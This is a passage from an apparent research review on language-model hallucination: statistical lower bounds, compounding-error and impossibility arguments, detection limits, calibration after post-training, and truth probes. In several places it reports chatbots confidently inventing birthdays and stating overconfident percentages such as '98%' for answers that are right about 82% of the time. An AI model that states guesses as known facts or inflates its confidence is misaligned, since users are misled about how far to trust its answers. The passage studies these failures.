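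More text might reveal it, and a model that matched the true distribution perfectly would make no errors, but this would take an impractically large amount of data. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

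### Is next-token prediction to blame?

The proof compares the model's distribution over whole statements with that of the training text, without reference to tokens or to how the model arrives at its distribution. Any distribution over documents can be written as a series of next-token probabilities, which multiply to give the probability of each document. The same bound would apply to a system that composed whole paragraphs at once, if its developers trained it to match the same text equally well. Kalai and colleagues remark that people also speak one word at a time.

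The theorem supports the worry behind premise 1, since it shows that rewarding likely text leads to false statements even when all the training text is true. But the cause is the goal of matching the distribution of text, so the bound no longer applies to a model trained further toward a different goal.

### Systems that escape

A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one made from a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It can answer questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is or what 3 + 8 equals, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models".

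An even simpler system that avoids errors is a program that always answers "I don't know." Suppose that 10% of the training examples are also "I don't know." This is the only response above the program's threshold. The program gives it a probability of 100%, but it makes up 10% of the training data, so δ is 0.9. Used as a judge, the program rejects every true date. Those dates make up 90% of the training data and so 45% of the test, which doubles to 0.9. The two terms cancel, so the bound allows an error rate of zero.

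The theorem rules out a model that reproduces the full range of human text and never states a falsehood. But a useful assistant doesn't have to reproduce all of that text. It could answer only the questions it has good grounds to answer and abstain on the rest, which would make it a more reliable source even though it would imitate the internet poorly.

Miscalibration is not enough to avoid errors if a model still makes new claims. Das and Srivastava (2026) show this in *Innovation*, using Kalai and Vempala's original framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. All the training statements are true, so a model that hallucinates must be innovating. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone cannot prevent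 this.

Their result depends on the assumption, also made by Kalai and Vempala, that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but false for arithmetic, where even Krestnikov's small models could solve problems that weren't in their training data.

Commercial chatbots have all had post-training, so the theorem does not imply that they must invent birthdays, but they have done so anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January. The correct date is in the autumn. The researchers think such guesses persist largely because benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

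### A test with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether errors rise with the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate. They began with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, taken from the film database IMDb. They varied how often statements were repeated, which let them set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. They trained each model on 10,000 statements and had it generate 10,000 more.

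The share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line with the singleton rate, from about 0% to about 50%. An error rate of half the singleton rate is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not try to verify it numerically, so their result supports the predicted direction of the relationship more than its exact size.

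They then deliberately miscalibrated some models by giving extra weight to a small part of the training data. In some cases, adding weight to 312 statements, about 6% of the data, halved the error rate. The model became overconfident about those statements and so produced uncertain ones, where most falsehoods arise, less often.

For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, on 10,000 made-up biographies. In one experiment, 27.65% of the training facts were singletons. Near the end of training, the researchers repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. In T5-Small, a model from Google, the rate of false statements in freely generated biographies then fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy at completing a particular fact stayed about the same, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

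The 40% figure does not hold for every network. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that heavy repetition could damage its ability to learn general rules. Their experiments show that developers can reduce errors by giving up some calibration, though how much they must give up depends on the model.

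### Models that can look things up

The birthday theorem assumes that the model has only its training data to go on, which is no longer true with retrieval. If software finds an obituary and adds it to the model's input, the answer can depend on the date printed there. The birthday bound relies on treating the date as if it were picked at random after the model's answers are fixed, so it no longer follows.

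The more general inequality, which includes the misclassification rate, still holds. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis covers models with search and retrieval. But a model that has retrieved the obituary may easily tell the right date from 364 wrong ones. Its misclassification rate can then be close to zero, in which case the minimum error rate implied by the inequality is also close to zero.

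Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about summaries and translations, which a model produces from a given document. They see no statistical reason why a model must add false claims to a summary, because software could in principle check each claim against the document and remove any that lack support. Models do add such claims, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

Retrieval helps only if the search finds the answer, and many birthdays appear in no public document. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, states that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. It adds that hallucinations are still avoidable because a model can abstain. When a search finds nothing, the model lacks the information it needs, like a base model asked for a stranger's birthday, and whether it guesses or abstains depends on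 its post-training.

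## Two general impossibility arguments: compounding errors and uncomputable answers

The birthday theorem applies only to models that closely match their training text, so post-training can produce a model that the theorem doesn't cover. Two other arguments are meant to apply to language models regardless of how they are trained. One is that errors compound with each token a model writes. The other is that no computer program can answer every question correctly.

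### Errors that multiply

The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called models that write one token after another "doomed". He assumed that each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, a 500-token answer is correct with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

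The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on *e*, and LeCun's slide gave no value for it. If *e* were 0.01%, about 95% of 500-token answers would be correct. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) also identifies three assumptions behind the formula: the error probability is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from one.

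The error probability is unlikely to be constant, because most tokens in an answer are easy to predict. Suppose only five of the 500 tokens carry a real risk of error, such as those in a name or a date, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The whole answer is then correct about 95% of the time.

LeCun has acknowledged that his argument assumes errors are independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that he called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a later version of the slide that includes it explicitly. If errors cluster, more answers have no errors. For example, 1% of all tokens could be wrong because half the tokens are wrong in 2% of answers and none are wrong in the other 98%.

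Recovery makes the largest difference. A model may write a wrong intermediate result and correct it two lines later. Miranda suggests an alternative formula in which an answer can go off track and come back. If the chance of going off track is 1% per token and the chance of returning is 10%, the answer has about a 91% chance of being on track after 500 tokens. Miranda proposes measuring which formula better fits real systems, particularly those in which a program checks each step, but reports no measurements.

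The formula does not depend on how a model was trained, and would apply equally to a person doing a long calculation by hand. It gives a reason to doubt that long answers will be free from error, but it doesn't prevent anyone from knowing their error rate, because a rate measured on whole answers already includes any compounding.

### What next-token training can fail to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, distinguish between generating text and learning from it. When a model generates text, it reads its own earlier tokens, so its errors can compound. During training it reads the true earlier tokens, a method known as teacher-forcing. If training has produced an accurate next-token predictor, software that checks each step and backs up after a mistake could still produce correct long answers with it. They therefore consider a more serious possibility,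 that training fails to produce an accurate predictor in the first place.

They designed a simple route-finding task to show this. The map has a central starting point with several arms of equal length, and the goal is at the end of one arm. The model receives the start, the goal, and the links between points in shuffled order, and has to write out the route. An easy method is to begin at the goal and trace the links to the start, since only one route leads back from the goal.

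Teacher-forcing did not teach the models this method. For every point after the first step, the input already contains the correct previous point, so a model only has to look up the link that leads onwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its trainer's cues. The shortcut does not help the model choose the first step, which requires knowing which arm leads to the goal. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it can learn the backward search only from that single token, and training does not reward a search that is only partly right.

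The researchers tested several networks, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different design. The networks fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they found the right route about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time when there are two arms. When the researchers started a model on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end. Models trained to write the route backwards, from goal to start, learned the task.

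The backward version is still next-token prediction, so the objective alone does not explain the failure. The order of the text also matters, and a model that wrote out the backward search before giving its answer would have an easier task. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that similar failures affect other tasks that require planning ahead, such as writing a story whose ending depends on its backstory, but they did not test this. Their result is a reason to expect a high error rate on a particular kind of problem, but not to distrust a model's answers about capital cities.

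### A guarantee about long passages

Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a more favourable result in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They show that minimising the next-token loss can produce a model whose long passages tests of limited size can barely distinguish from real ones. A test here is a program that reads the text so far and the next *k* tokens, then outputs 1 or 0. For example, it might output 1 when a bracket is never closed. Its "advantage" is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's passages and for real ones.

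The proof turns any successful test into a way of improving the model. If a test has an advantage of α, making the passages it flags less probable lowers the average loss per token by at least α²/(4*k*), and a somewhat larger network can include this correction. Developers could therefore train a network of one size and then a slightly larger one, without knowing what the tests are. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/(4*k*), no test of the permitted size has an advantage above ε against the smaller one. For passages of *k* = 100 tokens and an ε of 0.1, this threshold is 0.000025. The loss cannot keep falling by more than the threshold forever, and if the starting size is chosen at random from a large enough range, training two networks is enough at least 90% of the time.

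This result counts against the idea that predicting one token at a time must make long passages incoherent. But it guarantees only that the model's text resembles the training text, which ensures truth only if the training text is true. In Krestnikov's corpus, half of the solutions were wrong. A program that checked the algebra could not distinguish that corpus from the output of a model that also got half of its solutions wrong. If all the solutions in the training text were right and a small program could check them, the theorem would imply that nearly all of the model's solutions were right. But a small program cannot store every stranger's birthday, so a model could pass every test that a small program could run and still invent birthdays.

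The theorem is also limited in practice because it covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers used in most chatbots, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models did well only on the maps they had trained on, so their results do not contradict the theorem.

The running time the theorem allows can also grow exponentially with the length of the passage. Cao and Vempala give the example of a document that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Its author could have chosen the primes first and multiplied them, but a model that continues the text has to factor the number. If factoring is as hard as researchers generally assume, a next-token model with limited running time will fail once the numbers are large enough.

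### A function on which every model errs

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that every language model must sometimes be wrong, whatever its design, training or running time. They represent the truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to each question, and they count any other answer as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century:

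1. List the models. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model.
2. List all possible questions.
3. Make a table of every model's answer to every question.
4. Define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer on the table's diagonal, which is model 0's answer to question 0, model 1's answer to question 1, and so on.

In the small example below, the answers are numbers and the rule is to add 1 to the number on the diagonal.

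| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 7 | **5** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Every model in the list is wrong at least once. If a program can generate the list of models, a program can also compute the correct answers, so the questions themselves are answerable.

A small change to the argument makes each model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to question 2 can be a number that differs from the answers of models 0, 1 and 2, and the other questions follow the same pattern. Each model is then wrong on the question with its own number and on every later question.

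The proof constructs these "correct" answers to disagree with the models, rather than taking them from facts about the world. It therefore shows that no single model is right under every possible assignment of correct answers, but not that any model must be wrong about chemistry or history. The same limit applies to every computer program, including calculators and databases, so the result is not specific to next-token prediction.

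Xu and colleagues also name some ordinary problems that are too hard for existing models, such as listing every string of *n* characters that can be made from two given characters. There are 2ⁿ such strings, which is more than a million billion when *n* is 50. Listing them all would take too long, for people as well as for models.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that real questions and answers have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them and a system could in theory memorise them all. He adds that "I don't know" should not count as a false answer. Ziwei Xu and colleagues point out that their construction applies as soon as a model answers a question outside its training data. They also exempt models with access to databases and other tools, which can supply information missing from the training examples.

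The theorem shows that no language model can answer every conceivable question correctly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same kind of construction to draw a stronger conclusion, that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still very rarely be wrong on the ones people ask.

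### How infinitely many errors can be rare

Suppose that half of all the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions of more than 20 words, but only about one in a million of the questions people ask would be that long. A system that failed on all of these long questions and no others would hardly ever fail in practice.

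Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove that, with enough training examples, one training method can make the probability of error arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. The examples must all have acceptable answers, and their questions must come from the same distribution as the questions people will ask later.

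Their method is rote memorisation. The program stores every question and answer in its training data, returns the stored answer when a question appears again, and otherwise returns an empty string. With enough examples, it will have stored nearly all the short questions that people are likely to ask. The remaining questions, including the very long ones, are rare.

This requires an enormous amount of data. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, every method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. A practical system has to exploit regularities, such as the rules of arithmetic.

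Suzuki and colleagues use rote memorisation to show that diagonalisation cannot explain the errors people meet in practice, which must come from the data or the training method. They do not recommend memorisation itself. Their result does not affect the birthday bound, because that bound depends on which facts are missing from a limited training set.

The theorem therefore allows a known and very low error rate, provided that future questions resemble past ones. Bowen Xu objects that nobody can guarantee that they will. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and keeps expecting to be fed until the day the farmer kills it. The objection is sound, but it applies to everything that learns from experience, including people.

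### The cost of abstaining

A system can avoid all errors by abstaining on every question, so the harder problem is how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) studies systems that respond to each question with "yes", "no" or "abstain". A system is "sound" if its "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong, and it "covers" a set of questions if it answers "yes" or "no" to every question in the set.

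Imamura applies a classical result about formal theories of arithmetic. No computer program can respond to every sentence in such a theory and always say "yes" to those with a proof and "no" to those with a disproof. This holds even though any response is allowed for sentences that have neither.

A program could search through all possible proofs in order until it finds one that proves or disproves the sentence. This works for every sentence that has a proof or a disproof, but for the others the search never ends, so the program needs a rule for when to give up and abstain. Whatever the rule, the program will either give up too early on some sentence that has a proof or a disproof, or answer some of those sentences wrongly.

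The sets of provable and disprovable sentences are "computably inseparable", meaning that no program can sort all sentences into two groups with every provable sentence in one and every disprovable sentence in the other. A system that met the requirement would sort them this way, because its "yes" answers would form one group and all its other responses would form the second.

A program could store the right answer for any one sentence, but the theorem shows that no single program can answer correctly for all of them. The theorem does not apply to every branch of mathematics. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, has a procedure that settles every sentence, though Xu and colleagues note that the time it needs grows extremely fast with the sentence's length.

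A system that may abstain can therefore avoid all errors, but in some subjects it can do so only by leaving answerable questions unanswered. Imamura does not address how often a real chatbot would have to abstain, which depends on its training and on what people ask it.

### Detecting falsehoods from examples

Another approach is to let the model answer and have a separate program detect whether it produces falsehoods. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies whether such a detector could learn from examples. The detector starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by which statements are true in it. It then receives true statements from the actual world, one at a time, without being told which world that is. It can also check whether the model would produce any given statement. The detector succeeds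 if it eventually settles on the correct answer about whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists exactly when a program could identify the actual world from the same examples. Earlier work by E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that such identification is impossible for most collections of worlds.

Suppose a model produces statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only those up to some number are. The detector sees statement 1 again and again. It must eventually report that the model hallucinates, since statement 1 may be the only true one. It then sees statement 2 until it makes the same report, and so on through the whole list. Every statement turns out to be true, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector keeps reporting that it does.

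Detection is easier for some collections. In an example from the paper, the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. The greatest common divisor of the numbers shown so far eventually equals the unknown number, which identifies the actual world. Karbasi and colleagues write that no detector exists for this collection, which seems to be a slip, but their theorem does not depend on the example.

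Detection becomes possible for every such collection if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. The detector checks whether the model would produce each false statement, and reports a hallucination from the first match onward. If only the first three statements in the numbered list are true, statement 4 will eventually arrive with the label "false" and reveal the error.

Pretraining text rarely comes with such labels, but people mark answers as wrong during post-training. Karbasi and colleagues think their theorem partly explains why human feedback has been so useful. The theorem also weakens premise 3, because labelled falsehoods provide information that true text alone cannot.

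The theorem's verdict is about whether the model ever produces a falsehood, not whether a particular answer is true. The theorem also sets no deadline for reaching that verdict. Bowen Xu argues that a trained detector must generalise to new statements and can therefore make mistakes itself. The detector in the proof avoids this only because the labels eventually cover every possible statement, which no human reviewers could achieve.

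## Calibration before and after post-training

A model can avoid many errors by abstaining when it is unsure, but it needs some measure of how sure it is. Pretraining sets no target for confidence in an answer, because the loss scores only the probability of each token. Base models are nevertheless well calibrated on many kinds of question, which counts against premise 2, that people can trust a system only for what its developers optimised it to do. Post-training often damages this calibration, so later training can make a model less trustworthy as well as more.

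### Questions with lettered answers

When an answer is a single token, the probability the model gives that token is also its confidence in the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this to test base models from Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. One example question was who the first president of the United States was, with the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The researchers read off the model's probability for each letter, then checked how often options with a given probability were right.

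The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, including TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt, but it also depended on the format of the questions. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, because the models were biased against choosing it.

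Kadavath and colleagues also tested versions of the models that Anthropic had post-trained with human feedback, and these looked badly miscalibrated. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads the probabilities out, corrected most of the miscalibration on three tests. With two options, this turns probabilities of 99% and 1% into about 86% and 14%. The post-trained models' probabilities therefore still separated doubtful answers from safe ones, although the percentages were too extreme.

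OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the contrast widely known with two plots that compared the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The probabilities closely matched actual accuracy for the base model, but matched it much less well after post-training.

### Confidence in a meaning

Most questions come without lettered options. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so its probability for one answer is divided among many wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, measured confidence in the shared meaning as follows:

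1. Ask the model the same question 50 times, picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities.
2. Group the responses that give the same answer, however they word it. For most mathematics questions a simple program extracts the final answer, and for other questions a second language model does the grouping.
3. Treat the largest group as the model's answer, and that group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

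If 35 of 50 responses name Paris, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, about 70% of its answers at that level of confidence are right.

A calibrated model is still wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and the confidence score does not identify which ones. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the confidence is informative. A model that was 80% confident in every answer and right on 80% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone find the errors.

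Measuring how often a model's repeated responses agree can be very informative on strangers' birthdays, where a well-trained base model has to make errors. A model that guesses at random will give dozens of different dates in 50 responses. Each response states a date as if it were known, but the disagreement between them shows that the model is guessing.

### Why predicting text produces calibration

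Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Consider the part of its loss that depends on whether the answer in the text matches the model's favourite answer. If *c* is the model's confidence, this part averages

loss = −0.6 ln *c* − 0.4 ln(1 − *c*)

At *c* = 0.7 the loss is 0.696, and at *c* = 0.6 it is 0.673, the lowest possible value. The model can reach this minimum with the same kind of rescaling as in the birthday proof, multiplying the probability of every wording of its most probable answer by about 0.64, which leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. The improvement comes from correcting overconfidence and requires no new knowledge of the subject.

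The model writes one token at a time, which makes the correction harder. To reduce its total probability for Paris from 70% to 60%, it must start by changing the probabilities for the first token. It therefore has to estimate from the question alone how its responses would divide between Paris, Rome and Berlin, but it does not have to identify the correct answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues build their explanation from three claims, only one of which they prove in full.

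| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. | A full proof, with a version for models that are nearly calibrated |
| Pretraining leaves no such gain if the model could easily learn the correction. | An assumption, partly supported by an earlier theorem about training slightly larger networks |
| The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict how its own answers will divide. | A conjecture. They prove that a small addition to the network could make the correction, but not that training would find it. |

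The explanation yields three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained on rewards need not be calibrated, because the proof relies on cross-entropy loss or another proper scoring rule. Calibration can also fail when a model reasons step by step, since it often can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. Other researchers had made versions of these predictions before, but without a common explanation.

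In this argument, "right" means matching the answer in the text. When most documents repeat a mistake, the same pressure makes a model confident in that mistake.

### Testing the predictions

The Apple researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and from Google, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They tested both base models and instruction-tuned ones, which developers have post-trained to follow requests. The questions came from four sets:

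- GSM8K, which contains school-level mathematics word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, whose factual questions OpenAI chose because its older models found them hard

Each prompt contained five solved examples and called for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning.

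Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. A model can therefore get many trivia questions wrong while its confidence still matches its accuracy.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics, but it made base models underconfident. For example, 30 of 50 worked solutions might agree on the right answer while the other 20 make different mistakes and reach different answers. The confidence is then only 60%, even though the most common answer is almost always right. Krestnikov's arithmetic models also benefited from having their errors spread across many answers. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step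 by step were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition problems.

Another experiment tested the idea that calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers. The researchers attached a small trainable component to each of five Qwen base models and trained it to predict immediately the answers the model would eventually produce, using all three answer styles on GSM8K. Where the component predicted the answers well, the original model was well calibrated. The component did worst with step-by-step reasoning and with the smallest model, and those cases also had large calibration errors. This correlation across 15 cases supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

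### Which kinds of post-training do the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to separate the effects of different training stages. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the tokens of example answers. The third had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Only the third version was significantly miscalibrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the explanation predicts this pattern.

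These versions also differed in their training data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) removed that difference by training one small Qwen model in three ways on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and preference optimisation pushed confidence towards extremes. The Qwen model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment also showed that later training can restore calibration.

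Cross-entropy loss does not guarantee calibration, however. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure. Calibration got worse in 110 of them between the first and last passes through the fine-tuning data, although only two of the changes were statistically significant. Long training on a small dataset can lower the loss on that dataset while raising it on new questions. The argument from easy gains applies only if the loss on new questions is near its minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues say this is why image classifiers are often overconfident. Developers often keep training these classifiers after the loss on new images has begun to rise, but they usually stop training language models earlier.

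Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, extended the GPT-4 comparison to models from five developers. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in most families, though Mistral's models were an exception. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter whether or not it was right, which the researchers call polarisation. Raising the temperature can correct probabilities that are too extreme, but it cannot separate safe answers from doubtful ones once the model gives both the same probability.

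Calibration varied by developer among models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral produced polarised probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose written reasoning compares several options, were about as well calibrated as their base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

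A model's confidence can still be useful after reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) distinguishes confidence while a model is still reasoning from confidence in a finished solution. Supervised fine-tuning gave a better signal during reasoning, which helps software decide when to stop early. Reinforcement learning gave the best signal for choosing between finished solutions.

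The conversational format can also distort confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Having a chatbot check its own work in the same conversation is therefore risky.

### Commercial models in 2026

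People who use commercial chatbots usually cannot see token probabilities, but they can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, or ask the chatbot to state its confidence. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, compared the two methods on five commercial models, with 50 responses to each question.

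They made one change to the counting. An answer that comes top in a small sample has often done so partly by luck, so its share of that sample tends to be too high. Wang and colleagues therefore picked the most common answer from 25 responses and measured its share of the other 25. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The results for SimpleQA were:

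| Model | Answers right | Calibration error of stated confidence | Calibration error of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 51.5 points | 17.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 20.3 points | 34.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 37.7 points | 17.2 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 60.6 points | 34.9 points |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 60.2 points | 51.2 points |

Agreement between responses was the better guide for four of the five models, and for 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set across the study. But its errors were still large. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer in about 83.5% of responses, and that answer was right for only 48.2% of the questions. The figures for stated confidence may somewhat overstate the errors, because the researchers counted any response without a readable percentage as 100% confident.

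Nakkiran and colleagues had found base models well calibrated on SimpleQA with nearly the same method. Post-training is a likely reason for the difference, but the two studies tested different models, and Wang and colleagues did not test base versions of theirs.

Müller and colleagues got better results from agreement among ten responses to each prompt. They tested instruction-tuned and reasoning models on science and mathematics questions that often required long reasoning. Agreement was well calibrated, even on graduate-level questions where responses averaged about 2,400 tokens. This qualifies the Apple finding that step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration. The two results may differ partly because of how calibration was measured. Müller and colleagues' summary score is a correlation, which is high if accuracy rises with agreement, so a model could score well while being underconfident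 throughout. The kind of question probably matters too, because wrong calculations tend to produce different answers, whereas a model can repeat the same wrong name or date every time.

The Apple theory doesn't cover stated confidence, which is a separate skill. When a model writes "I am 90% sure", the number is itself generated text, and the argument from easy gains gives no reason to expect it to match how the model's answers would divide over repeated samples. Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models mostly chose from a few high numbers, which did not correlate with accuracy.

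Some newer models are better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests the probabilities that models state on multiple-choice questions. It uses the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that penalises the squared gap between those probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and was slightly too cautious on every type of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models beat the benchmark's human tester. Larger size and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

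*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents that answer questions and found that models from two developers differed sharply in calibration. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. In the simpler version of the test, 123 answers in that band had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right, so the model was wrong about eleven times as often as its stated confidence implied. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

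A reader who knows this record can treat GPT-5.6 Sol's "98%" as roughly 82% on similar questions. This correction gives a usable error rate for the whole batch but does little to identify the wrong answers, because nearly all the answers come with the same high stated confidence.

### Unfamiliar questions

Any such correction depends on future questions resembling the ones in the test. Kadavath and colleagues examined this by adding an output to their models that estimated the chance of getting a question right before the model answered it. They trained this output on how often the model was right when it answered each trivia question 30 times. The largest models' estimates were very well calibrated on new trivia questions.

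On other tasks, the estimates still helped to separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but the percentages were often badly off. They were uniformly low on a word-completion task, for example. The researchers then trained the output on four kinds of task and tested it on mathematics word problems, which were not among the four. Its estimates for these problems had mostly been too low before this training, and afterward they were too high.

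Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, suggest why such training doesn't transfer well. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked whether the model would be right. In other subjects, they tracked how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others. A strong preference often goes with a correct answer, but not when the model is consistently wrong.

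Common misconceptions are a likely source of miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that base models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, because its correct answers differ from what people often write. Kadavath and colleagues found that their large models were calibrated on those questions, but the correct answer was listed among the options. Without the options, a model that has absorbed a misconception may repeat it in nearly all of its 50 responses, and that agreement would look like knowledge.

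## Truth inside the network: from a toy model to large ones

Checking whether a model's responses agree cannot expose a misconception the model has absorbed, but examining the activations inside the network might. In many language models, the activations differ between true and false statements, even though pretraining never labels statements as true or false. This counts against premise 2, because it means a model can become sensitive to truth without anyone optimising it for that. It also matters for honesty, because a model can be honest only if it represents some things as true.

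A linear probe multiplies each number in the list that one layer produces for a token by a fixed weight, then adds up the results. Researchers use labelled examples to choose weights that make the total high for true statements and low for false ones. If we picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, the weights define a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate.

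### Why a predictor might track truth

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also call the Earth flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

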